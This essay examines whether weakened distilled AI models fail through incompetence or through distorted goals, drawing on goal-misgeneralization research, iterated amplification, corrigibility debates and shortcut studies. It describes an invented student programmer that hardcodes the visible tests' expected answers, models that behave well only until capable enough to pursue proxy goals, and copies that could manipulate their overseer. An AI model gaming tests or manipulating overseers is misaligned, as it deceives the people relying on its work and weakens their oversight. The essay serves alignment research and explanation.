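# Do capacity-limited AI systems fail through incompetence or by pursuing distorted goals?

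## Two ways a weakened copy of an AI system can fail

In distillation, developers collect the answers that one AI model, the teacher, gives to a large number of inputs, and train a second model, the student, to give the same answers. The teacher is a model that already does the job well. Sometimes developers train the student instead on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word, which carry more information than the one word it produced. They usually do this because a smaller student answers faster and runs on cheaper hardware. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* discusses using distillation for safety, by training a weak model that developers trust on the recorded work of a stronger one that they don't, in the hope that the weak model learns the skills but not the bad aims.

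A student's capacity is how complex a behaviour it can represent. This depends on its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), the numerical precision of those values, and how much computation it may use for each answer. Longer training helps up to a point, but a capacity-limited student can't reproduce all of the teacher's behaviour however long it trains.

The student therefore can't reproduce everything the teacher does, and there is dispute about what it loses. It might keep the teacher's aim but pursue it badly. It might instead learn a simpler aim that looked the same as the teacher's during training, and pursue that well. Or its mistakes might not follow any aim.

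### A student programmer

In an invented example, a company has a large model that writes programs from written specifications. To get the same service at a tenth of the price, the company distils the large model into a small one, called the student. Every job comes with tests, which run the program on sample data and compare the result with the right answer. The student can see some of the tests while it works. The company withholds the others and runs them afterwards.

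One day the student is asked to write a program that calculates what each customer owes from a shop's list of orders. According to the specification, refunds reduce the total, and an order that appears twice counts once. The student sees five of the twelve tests. By chance, none of those five contains a refund or a repeated order, but all seven hidden tests do. The student's program passes all five visible tests and fails all seven hidden ones.

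The intended goal is a program that meets the specification, which is what the company wants and what we assume the teacher delivers. Passing the visible tests is a proxy, a simpler goal that agrees with the intended one in most training cases. On nearly every job the student trained on, the teacher's programs both met the specification and passed the visible tests. The student could therefore have learned either goal, and we can't tell which from the five passes and seven failures.

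### Aim and skill as separate axes

People who work on game-playing programs rarely need to distinguish incompetence from distorted goals, because they rank programs by how often they win. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) separates the two by describing two imaginary Go players. One is best described as trying to win, but loses to moderately skilled opponents. The other is extremely good at steering its games toward an outcome other than winning, such as filling the corners or producing pretty patterns.

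The post describes how to build the second player. Strong Go programs combine a value network, which rates how promising a board position is, with a search procedure that plays out many possible continuations and picks moves leading to highly rated positions. The second player has the same search, but its value network gives somewhat arbitrary ratings. It therefore steers the game very competently toward bad positions, and its win-loss record is that of a weak player even though its search is intact.

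The standard definition for the axis of aim comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who proposed it in 2018 and restated it in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. A system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want it to do, and misaligned if it isn't, regardless of its knowledge or ability. Suppose the student programmer misreads "an order that appears twice" as "a customer who orders twice" and writes the wrong program as a result. The student still counts as aligned, because it was trying to do what the company wanted and was mistaken about what that was. A student that aims only to pass the visible tests counts as misaligned even when its programs happen to be correct.

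The definition is much easier to apply to a human assistant than to a small neural network. It is hard to say where being wrong about what someone wants becomes wanting something else. The word "trying" also stops applying at the lowest levels of skill, since a model that can't make sense of a request isn't trying to satisfy it or to do anything else. Capacity-limited students can be close to that level.

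### A criterion that looks only at behaviour

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, studies models that behave well in training and badly in new situations. It offers a way to talk about a model's goal without settling what goes on inside the model, using a criterion based on two notions.

A model is capable of a task in some setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching the task from scratch. Tuning can mean rewriting the prompt or doing a little extra training. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does well at that goal without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new situation, the model is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. The definition doesn't require the model to have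 desires or an internal representation of its goal. Shah and colleagues call the capability half of the definition provisional, which seems right because people could disagree about what counts as "quickly".

In capability misgeneralization, by contrast, the agent's skills fail. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape in the correct order, usually by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it stopped near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it around every obstacle and was penalized repeatedly. Its skills still worked, but it had the wrong goal and scored far below zero, while an agent that stands still or moves at random in that landscape usually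 scores 0 or 1.

That isn't a general rule. The simulated world deducted points for wrong spheres, so an agent that competently pursued the wrong goal scored badly there. In the shop example, an honest mistake in the refund code could cost the company as much as a deliberate cheat. Honest failures of this kind are usually called "benign incompetence", but "benign" describes only the system's aim, and the damage can still be serious.

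Shah and colleagues also explain why training may not determine which behaviour a model learns. Training searches for parameter values that score well on the training data. Two quite different settings of the parameters can score equally well there and behave differently only in new situations. Which one training finds depends on the model's built-in biases and on chance factors such as its random starting values. In the case they describe, the model could have ended up with either. The case of a capacity-limited student is more complicated, because no setting of its parameters can reproduce the teacher's full behaviour.

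Goal misgeneralization requires that the model be capable of the intended goal. Where it isn't, Shah and colleagues say they would speak of a capability failure. Under this definition, a student too small to write correct refund code, however much quick tuning it gets, has a capability failure even if it is expert at satisfying the visible tests. Yet that student is competently pursuing the wrong goal. For small students it makes more sense to speak of a distorted goal, meaning an aim other than the intended one, pursued with working skill, whether or not the student could have achieved the intended one. Goal misgeneralization is then the special case in which it could.

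### What each failure looks like in the code

Go back to the program with five passes and seven failures, and open it up.

In one version, the section that handles refunds adds the money when it should subtract it. The section that handles repeated orders detects them correctly but deletes both copies when it should keep one. Everything in the program, including the parts that don't work, makes sense as an attempt to meet the specification. This is benign incompetence, and a more capable programmer with the same aim would have written much the same program without the mistakes.

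Another version has no such sections. The program compares its input with the sample data from the five visible tests and, if it finds a match, returns that test's expected answer. For any other input it returns zero. Writing this took some ability, since the student had to read the tests, work out what they check and produce code that satisfies them exactly. The student was pursuing a distorted goal, which was to pass the visible tests rather than calculate bills correctly. With more skill of the same kind, the student would disguise the table of answers better, but the shop's customers would still get the wrong bill.

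Many programs are harder to classify. A program that adds up the orders correctly but leaves out refunds could come from a student that lost track of a sentence in the specification, or from one that stopped as soon as the visible tests passed. A single program may not be enough to tell which happened, so the student has to be tested further under different conditions.

The other possibility is inconsistent failure, in which errors vary from one attempt to the next and serve no stable aim. It only shows up when the company runs the same job several times. The first attempt handles refunds but crashes on repeated orders, and the second handles repeated orders but crashes on refunds. The third uses an undefined variable, and the fourth passes all twelve tests. Any one of the failures might look like a slip or a shortcut, but no single aim explains them all.

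Because aim and skill are separate axes, a student can fail on both. It might set out to build the table of answers but copy two answers down wrongly, so that it fails even the visible tests. Another student might write honest, general programs for easy jobs and fall back on tables for hard ones. Its aim seems to depend on its ability, since it tries to meet the specification where it can and to pass the visible tests where it can't. Neither "incompetent" nor "misaligned" alone describes this student well, because its lack of skill caused its change of aim.

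### When copies help to train the next copy

A company can fix one bad billing program, but the difference between the two kinds of error matters more in training schemes where each copy helps to produce its successor. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed the best-known of these schemes, usually called iterated distillation and amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In the amplification step, a person breaks a question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. The person and copies together can handle somewhat harder questions than one copy alone. In the distillation step, developers train the model to predict the group's final answers directly, and the improved model supplies the copies for the next round. The model starts out answering at random, first learns whatever the person could answer unaided,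 and after many rounds should approximate the work of an enormous team. The evidence for this is thin. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program standing in for the person.

If distillation makes the model less skilled, the person has weaker assistants in the next round, but can partly compensate by asking smaller questions or by comparing several copies' answers to the same question. But if distillation shifts the model's aim, every copy has the same shift, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal it. The person also depends on the copies for summaries and predictions. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, points out that the copies could take control of the person's decisions without conspiring, if they shared a bias and were good enough at manipulation.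 Christiano's *Prize for probable problems*, which offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, lists among the possible fatal obstacles errors or malign optimization that amplification makes worse and nobody can easily control.

The asymmetry isn't perfect, since comparing the copies also won't reveal a blind spot they all share. But unlike a distorted goal, a blind spot doesn't tend to make the copies work around the person's corrections.

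The damage matters if the next round doesn't repair it. AlexMennen treats AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, as a working example of the same cycle. Its search step improves both aim and skill, and training a network to imitate the search loses a little of both. For a while the program may steer toward positions it has wrongly rated as good, but the ratings improve as play shows where those positions lead. On this view, it is acceptable for distillation to degrade a model's aim somewhat, as long as the next amplification step corrects it. But AlphaGo Zero can rely on the rules of Go to determine who won. Christiano and colleagues say their method differs from such programs mainly in having no external objective, because the task is defined only by how the person divides questions and combines answers. If a copy's aim has drifted, the person is the only part of the system that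 could notice, and the person is working from what the copies report.

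## The case for harmless incompetence

The most reassuring view of distillation is that a student too small to copy its teacher keeps the teacher's aim and loses only some of the skill. Four claims support this view. Imitation doesn't reward the student for pursuing a rival goal, because the student is trained only on what the teacher did. The student uses its aim on every task but each skill on only a few, so training should preserve the aim longest. A weak student lacks the skill to pursue a wrong goal well. Finally, if developers combine copies of the student and distil the result again, the next round can repair damage from the last one.

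This composite case draws much of its material from Christiano and AlexMennen, but they were writing about a training scheme for very capable systems, and neither claimed that a small student always keeps its teacher's aim. The argument from how often a student uses its aim is a reconstruction, and neither of them is responsible for it.

### Imitation and reward

In reinforcement learning, developers write a rule that scores behaviour, and training strengthens whatever scores well. Christiano wrote in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) that it isn't clear where to get a rule that faithfully tracks what people care about. If the company had trained its student programmer this way, with the visible tests as the score, a program that looks up the five expected answers would have earned full marks. When the student is trained to imitate the teacher instead, the same program counts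 as an error, because the teacher never wrote one like it.

So training doesn't push the student toward the wrong goal, but it doesn't always push the student away from it either. On most jobs the two goals lead to the same program, and imitation can't penalize the student for writing it for the wrong reason. When the student can't match the teacher, what it does instead depends on how the distillation loss weighs different kinds of error. The argument also assumes that the teacher doesn't cheat. If one in two hundred of the teacher's programs contains a table of answers, the student learns from those too.

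People who have examined Christiano's scheme disagree about how much can go wrong in the distillation step. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, had no real objection to it. He thought it might add a little noise, and that whether it works is a matter for experiment. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thought that making this step safe was the hardest part of the approach. The reassuring view depends on the errors being random, because errors that all lean the same way would shift the system's aim instead of leaving it roughly where it was.

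### How often the student needs its aim

Suppose the student trains on 1,000 jobs. Refunds come up in 40 and repeated orders in 25, but every job requires a program that meets the specification. If the student doesn't have room for everything, it scores best by keeping what it needs most often. It would fail 40 jobs if it forgot about refunds, but all 1,000 if it didn't know what the programs were for.

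That comparison is somewhat misleading, because a student that swaps the intended goal for a proxy still has an aim, and it loses only the jobs where the two goals lead to different programs. If there are ten such jobs, confusing "meet the specification" with "pass the visible tests" loses a quarter as many jobs as forgetting refunds. The frequency argument is therefore a good reason to expect the student to have some aim, but little reason to expect the right one.

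A defender can reply that the right aim may take little capacity to learn. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano calls a system corrigible if it helps people find and correct mistakes in it, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He thinks a system doesn't need a particularly accurate model of someone's preferences to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie. Similarly, the student programmer could know next to nothing about accounting and still predict that the company would object to a table of five answers.

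Christiano also expects corrigibility to survive small errors. He writes that if a system cooperates only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in values turns the two into adversaries. Wei Dai explained the hope similarly in a comment on *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*. A system with slightly wrong values may have a motive to manipulate people or stop them turning it off, and intuitively it would take a bigger mistake in learning corrigibility to have the same result. Wei Dai also warned that this could be an illusion. Christiano took the worry seriously, and half of the $10,000 from his *Prize for probable problems* went to Wei Dai's post on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces and the discussion around it.

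### The skill it takes to do the wrong thing

Christiano argues that it is easier to judge whether a plan would mislead someone than to come up with a plan that does. The student would have to guess which checks the company runs, write code that passes them and make it look like an honest attempt in order to fool the company about refunds. It only has to answer one yes-or-no question to see that the company would object. So there should be a range of ability at which a model can tell that a deception is unwelcome but couldn't carry one out. Christiano mostly limits the claim to situations like those in training.

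The case for harmless incompetence is partly a claim about deception, but a system can sometimes pursue a wrong goal without deceiving anyone. If refund code is judged by five tests, for example, writing a table of the five expected answers is far easier than writing code that works. Experiments can measure how much ability it takes to exploit a proxy, but weakness seems to rule out elaborate wrong goals while leaving simple ones within reach.

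Armstrong argues that a student's good behaviour isn't evidence of a good aim if the student is too weak to behave otherwise. For example, a spam filter is safe as long as it can't influence which messages people send or receive, and a box-moving program is safe as long as it can't look more than 16 moves ahead. He argues that nearly every system is aligned only for certain tasks and up to a certain level of power, and concludes that "preserving alignment" isn't a valid concept.

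Let Aₙ be the model after n rounds, Tₙ the tasks it attempts, and Pₙ the policies (ways of acting) open to it. Armstrong accepts that some process could guarantee that if Aₙ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ, then Aₙ₊₁ is also aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ. But each round is meant to produce a more capable model for bigger tasks, so the scheme needs Aₙ₊₁ to be aligned on Tₙ₊₁ using Pₙ₊₁, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

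The weaker guarantee is mostly enough for a company that distils its AI programmer once, because the student does the teacher's old jobs and can do less than the teacher could. The objection starts to matter when someone gives the student longer to think, more attempts or access to the test files. If the student has a wrong aim that only its weakness kept hidden, the extra power will make its behaviour worse.

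Christiano had already written in *Corrigibility* that he should have been arguing for corrigibility rather than "benignity", his earlier word for good intentions. He argued that a system that keeps people informed and helps them correct it should continue to do so when its tasks change, even if it doesn't start with exactly the right values. Armstrong wasn't persuaded, because he had repeatedly failed to get the strong form of corrigibility to work, for reasons that seemed fundamental to him.

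A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* raised the related concern that alignment depends heavily on what a system does in extreme situations, which is hard to test. Christiano answered that his main concern was whether the system stays corrigible in those situations. He thought corrigibility was probably a coherent concept and easy enough to learn, but he was far from certain, and he was even less confident that training could prevent catastrophic failures in unfamiliar situations. The best reply to Armstrong therefore relies on corrigibility, even though Christiano, its main advocate, wasn't sure it could be clearly defined.

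A student with the right aim can also do a lot of damage because it lacks context, not just skill. Armstrong points out that whether it is all right to kill a pigeon depends on whether it is one of thousands in the city or the last male passenger pigeon. A copy working on one small piece of a task usually can't tell. Giving every copy the full context defeats the purpose of splitting up the task, and he thinks that spelling out every trade-off in advance is as hard as building a fully friendly AI. In the shop example, a student told to delete repeated orders might delete the only record of them. A defender can answer that the company can keep such jobs away from a clumsy student, as it would with a new employee, and that a well-meaning student won't work around the restriction. That is a fair answer as long as the company knows what the student is clumsy at.

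### Repair between rounds

AlphaGo Zero illustrates how later rounds can repair earlier damage. The program learns two functions of the board: p, which predicts the move the program will eventually choose, and v, which predicts who will win. To pick a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search, using p and v to decide which continuations to explore. Training then adjusts p to predict the outcome of the search directly. A better p improves the search, which in turn changes what p must learn to predict. Christiano compares the search to amplification and the retraining of p to distillation.

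Suppose v overrates positions in which the program holds a large but weakly defended territory. The search will find clever ways to reach those positions, but a few moves after reaching them, the program will predict a worse result, and training will then lower v's rating of them. Retraining p loses some of the improvement from search, because p only approximates what the search found. Since AlphaGo Zero works, AlexMennen infers that the gain from each search must exceed the loss from each retraining.

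An invented example shows how much the correction matters. Suppose each distillation adds two points of drift from the intended aim, and each amplification removes half of the accumulated drift. After successive distillations the drift is 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 points, and it never passes 4. Without correction, it would reach 40 points after twenty rounds if every error pointed the same way. In general, if distillation adds d points and amplification removes a fraction r, drift levels off at d/r.

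A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* observed that the rules of Go provide the correction, since somebody wins a simulated game even if both players move at random. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than his scheme and more likely to be stable. He had never proposed copying its search directly, because searching for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world wouldn't preserve alignment. He hoped that a model that already wants, in some sense, to be aligned would become smarter and more aligned if it could think for longer.

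The user eric_langlois, who won $3,000 of Christiano's prize money, doubted that people could keep the two apart. A tempting approach for the person in the amplification step is to ask what an action would lead to, ask how good that outcome is, and repeat. This is a search, and it fails wherever the person misjudges an outcome. In another entry under *Prize for probable problems*, a commenter proposed an experiment on AlphaZero, a Go program of the same family. In AlphaZero, the judgement of who has won is fixed, always correct and based on the whole board. The commenter suggested relaxing some of these conditions, for example by letting the program influence the judge, and watching for strange or unstable behaviour. This would directly test how far the Go result applies to a scheme in which a person is the judge.

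Without a referee, correction has to be one of the system's own goals. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano explains why it might be. Even a system with only a rough model of its overseer's preferences will predict that the overseer would like the model to improve. It will therefore try to build successors that are closer to those preferences than it is. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small stumbles don't matter, rather than along a balance beam. He admits that this is a simplification, that some small changes to a system would still make it fall, and that drift large enough to destroy corrigibility won't correct itself.

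Combining copies' answers removes some errors that don't come from such a motive. Suppose each copy gets a bill wrong one time in five, independently of the others, and the person takes the majority answer. With five copies, the result is wrong at most about 6% of the time, and with fifteen, about 0.4%. Voting doesn't remove errors that all the copies share. In the drift example, suppose neither the person nor the copies can detect a quarter of the two points of drift added each round. The visible drift levels off at 3 points, while the hidden drift grows by half a point a round and reaches 10 points after twenty rounds.

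*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes this objection through an analogy with a cargo ship. Builders who can test their ship only on a lake will soon fix the leaks, but fixing what goes wrong there won't be enough to ensure that it survives an ocean storm after ten years of wear. That depends on how well they understand the differences between the lake and the ocean. AI developers have a further handicap, because the easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, which may only teach the model to pass the tests. The post concedes that each repair improves the odds a little. It is also about future systems that do research and redesign themselves, so its pessimism applies only partly to a small AI billing programmer.

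Amplification can introduce a distortion that imitation alone wouldn't. Armstrong imagines a person who runs many copies on a problem and stops as soon as one produces a plan the person likes. Distilling that process gives a model that is good at quickly producing plans the person will accept. After a few more rounds, he suggests, it will be extremely good at manipulating the person. Every imitation could be faithful, because the person rewarded a rival goal when choosing among the copies. Armstrong thinks this flaw is easy to fix but worries about the ones nobody has found.

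Someone who finds the objections to repair between rounds damning can still believe that a single student keeps its teacher's aim. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, separates two foundations of Christiano's programme: the intuition that people could build AI systems that only do what their supervisors would want, and the algorithms (repeated amplification and distillation) that might produce such systems. The objections mostly apply to the algorithms.

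### What the view predicts

If a student fails through incompetence, it should do better with more time or more attempts. A student that writes correct refund code on one attempt in five has an 89% chance of producing at least one correct program in ten independent attempts. Extra attempts only help with skills the student partly has, since a student without the capacity to store the refund rule will fail all ten times. Random errors with no aim behind them would also average out, so improvement is evidence against a distorted goal but doesn't show that the student was trying to meet the specification.

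The student's mistakes also shouldn't favour any proxy. An honest student that was weak on refunds and repeated orders would also have got five passes on the visible tests and seven failures on the hidden ones, so that score alone doesn't show that the student was pursuing a proxy. If the company chose the visible tests at random for each job, an incompetent student should fail visible and hidden tests at similar rates. The rates needn't be identical, because honest programmers use the tests they can see to find their mistakes.

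Closing a loophole should barely change an honest student's score either. After the student hands in its program, the company could replace the sample data in the visible tests with new data of the same kind. A program that relied on a table of answers would then stop working.

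## The case for a distorted goal

On the opposite view, a student that runs out of capacity is likely to replace part of the intended goal with a rough proxy, because the proxy takes less capacity to represent. The student then pursues the proxy with whatever skill it has. This requires only that such a proxy exists and that it and the intended goal rarely call for different behavior in the training data.

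### Aligned only on the training data

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for this view. It considers trained models that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the model. Developers choose the training objective but not this inner one. Because training selects models by their outputs, the inner objective can be wrong as long as the outputs look right. The paper calls a model pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on past training data but not across the situations it may encounter later.

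One kind of distorted goal is proxy alignment, in which a model pursues something that correlates with the intended goal during training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a cleaning robot that aims to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It cleans well until it gets a chance to scatter the dust back on the floor and sweep again. Another robot aims to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans well until it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. A student programmer that aims to pass the visible tests is also proxy aligned.

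Capacity matters most directly in approximate alignment, where the model's objective is roughly the intended one but contains errors because the model can't represent the intended one exactly. The student programmer's notion of "meets the specification" might cover most requirements but miss any that depend on reading two sentences together. The student would then treat an incomplete program as finished.

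In the remaining form, suboptimality alignment, a model with the wrong objective behaves well because of some defect, such as faulty reasoning, missing information or too little computation. A robot that aims to minimize the amount of stuff in existence will clean a room if it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It will stop once it learns that the dirt still exists. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a model with two strategies for reaching its wrong objective, a simple one that happens to suit the developers and a complicated one that doesn't. The model behaves well until it has run long enough to find the complicated one.

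So a weak student that behaves well may stop doing so when it becomes more capable. Suppose the student programmer aims only to pass the visible tests, but can't reliably work out what they check. Its best chance of passing is to write honest programs like the teacher's, so it does. If the company then gives it more time for each job, it can read the tests closely enough to build a table of answers instead. Armstrong objected that weakness can hide a bad aim, and here it also produces the good behaviour.

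Shah and colleagues observed something similar in a small simulated world where an agent earned reward for chopping down trees. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best policy was to cut fewer when they were scarce. At first the agent acted at random and rarely cut anything, so there were usually ten trees. As it became better at chopping, it cut down every tree in most of its environments and earned almost no reward for a long time. Until then, chopping faster had always earned more reward, so its behaviour had been consistent with both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". The agent eventually recovered because it was still learning from the reward. A student that stops training when the company deploys it wouldn't get that correction.

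### What a proxy saves

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why training might settle on a proxy, and two of them seem to get stronger as models shrink.

Pursuing a proxy takes less computation than pursuing the real goal. Humans avoid pain without working out why it is bad for them. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Evolution made children averse to pain, so they don't need that reasoning, and training can give a model a similar shortcut. Hubinger and colleagues infer that penalizing a model for the time it takes could favour a proxy even if the proxy works less well than the real goal. A company applies this kind of pressure when it distils a model to make it faster.

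A proxy can also be simpler than the intended objective. Many more objectives agree with the intended one on the training data than agree with it everywhere, so Hubinger and colleagues expect that in most cases several pseudo-aligned models will be less complex than any robustly aligned one.

An invented example shows how this could misdirect training. In 98 of every 100 training jobs, the visible tests cover the whole specification, so the rule "keep writing until the visible tests pass" leads to the same program as the teacher's. In the other two, the teacher also meets a requirement that no visible test covers. Learning to check the full specification would lower the student's loss on only those two jobs. Suppose the student has room for one more skill, and learning to handle calendar dates would fix five other jobs. A student that learns dates would fail two of the 100 jobs, while one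 that learns to check the specification would fail five, so training would favour dates.

After deployment, customers write the visible tests themselves, less carefully, and the tests miss a requirement in 30 out of 100 jobs. The student that learned dates fails all 30 in the same way, by satisfying the tests and omitting whatever they leave out. The student that learned to check the specification still fails five. The student that learned dates looked better in training but fails six times as often in use, and more training on the same mix of jobs wouldn't change which student looks better.

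*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers training environments that are ambiguous between two goals, meaning that the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. It shows that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, but not how often this happens. A capacity-limited student can go wrong with less ambiguity. In the example, two jobs in 100 do distinguish the goals, and the student would learn from them if it had enough capacity.

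Training on more jobs of that kind may not fix the problem if the student is small enough. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical case in which a student learns from a teacher's labels to sort inputs into two classes. In that case, a low-capacity student learns only the part of the teacher's knowledge that it can represent, however much of that knowledge the data exposes. If a student lacks the capacity to check a specification, more examples of checking won't help.

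The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the right goal takes more capacity than the proxy. Hubinger and colleagues think that representing a goal takes more capacity when the input gives few clues about how to pursue it, as with early humans, who had no way to learn about DNA. The student, by contrast, gets the specification as part of its input and doesn't have to store it, which supports Christiano's suggestion that the right goal may take little capacity. But the student still has to read each specification and compare its program with every line, so even if storing the goal takes little capacity, acting on it takes computation on every job.

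### Agents that kept their skills

The best-known evidence that trained systems do this comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. They trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The network still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

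They also trained agents with the coin moved in some of the levels. Moving it in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels helped further. Even the agent that had never seen a moved coin missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin had some effect on its behavior.

Exceptions worked less quickly in another game from Langosco and colleagues, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

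An agent can also value a means too highly. In a game of keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to look for keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

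*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores its agents on the proxy goal as well as the true goal, although the proxy goal played no part in their training. In levels that separate the two goals, agents that did badly on the true goal still did well on the proxy, so they had kept enough skill to pursue it. This suggests that they were not simply confused by unfamiliar levels.

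Shah and colleagues got a similar result without reinforcement learning, using Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt instructed Gopher to give the value of an expression, such as x + y − 3, once all the variables were known. It included ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the model first asks the user for the unknown values. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the right answer only after the user had told it. Gopher could do the arithmetic, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

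Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce such failures, so the examples don't show how common the failures are. The team called for research on how goal misgeneralization changes with scale.

### Smaller models and shortcuts

The most relevant recent work on model size is mostly about classifiers rather than agents. In classifiers, the counterpart of a proxy is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in general.

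Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, trained networks to recognize which of 102 web services encrypted internet traffic belonged to. The teacher had 2.3 million parameters and the students about 101,000. In one experiment, Abbasi added an artificial clue to the data. The clue narrowed down which service was correct in a fixed share of training cases and was random in the rest. Abbasi then measured how much each network's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell when the clue pointed to a wrong service instead of the right one.

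| Share of training cases with a correct clue | Fall in teacher's score | Fall for student trained without a teacher | Fall for distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 90% | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.870 |

When the clue was imperfect, both students relied on it nearly twice as much as the teacher did. Distillation made little difference, which suggests that the cause was size rather than the training method. But the students also had a different design from the teacher and made twice as many passes through the training data. Abbasi had preregistered a prediction that distillation would increase reliance on the clue, which was wrong, and noticed the pattern with size only in the results.

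Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, compared more model sizes and found less consistent results. They distilled language and image models at several scales, most of them trained with methods meant to discourage shortcuts. Students generally relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did, especially when the student was much smaller. A bigger teacher didn't reliably help. Under ordinary training, the smallest student scored 6.5 points lower on cases where shortcuts fail than on ordinary test cases, and with a larger teacher that gap grew to 8.1 points. But students sometimes gave right answers where their teachers were wrong, and small students were sometimes more robust than larger ones.

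If small students rely on shortcuts because they lack the capacity for anything better, it should be hard to train them to stop. *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) hints at this. It describes a method for pushing students away from the crude features their teachers used early in training. The method improved accuracy over ordinary distillation in 12 of 13 teacher–student pairs, but the paper suggests that severely compressed students may still need crude cues to tell classes apart. However, the training method also causes some of the failures. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026), simple forms of distillation fell to nearly random performance on test images after training on data with artificial false clues, while a more advanced method, SubDistill, still performed well. A student that fails under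 one method may therefore have had the capacity to do better.

### Objections and replies

The CoinRun agent wasn't obviously short of capacity, and its ability to learn from exceptions in 2% of levels counts as much against as for the argument that limited networks learn proxies because they take less capacity. In the invented example, the student also had two exceptions in every 100 cases, but it ignored them because it had no room for them. A network with enough room seems to make good use of such exceptions. Defenders of the distorted-goal view can answer that if a network learns a proxy even when it has room for the real goal, it is more likely to do so when room is short. That is plausible, but Langosco and colleagues didn't vary the size of their network, so CoinRun can't confirm it. Some evidence from systems trained on a flawed reward also points the other way. In *The Effects of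 Reward Misspecification* (2022), larger models earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true one.

Most of these agents learned from reward, whereas a student learns from a teacher that already has the right goal. The student can still learn the wrong one. If a teacher that seeks coins plays the original CoinRun levels, a student copying it always sees the player run to the right and stop at a coin. The student can't tell from those recordings whether the teacher was trying to reach the coin or just to run right. Models trained on correct answers also learn proxies. OpenAI cites a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray rather than the signs of disease.

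It is harder to answer the objection that a proxy-like pattern of behaviour doesn't prove that the model has a goal inside it. The CoinRun agent itself gives reason for doubt. One part of its network chose moves, and another estimated how many points were still to come. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running to the right all 114 times it got there, past the position with the highest estimate. The two parts had learned different proxies, so it is hard to say what "the agent's goal" was.

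Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test that compares how well two explanations predict a path. One is that an agent was seeking some reward, and the other is that a device was following a fixed rule mapping observations to actions. If the agent explanation predicts the path better but the path earns little of the intended reward, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. On a grid, the test gave a 0.9999 probability that an agent produced a path leading to the goal's old location, and a 0.07 probability for a mostly random path. But the researchers generated those paths by rule instead of taking them from trained networks, and they admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

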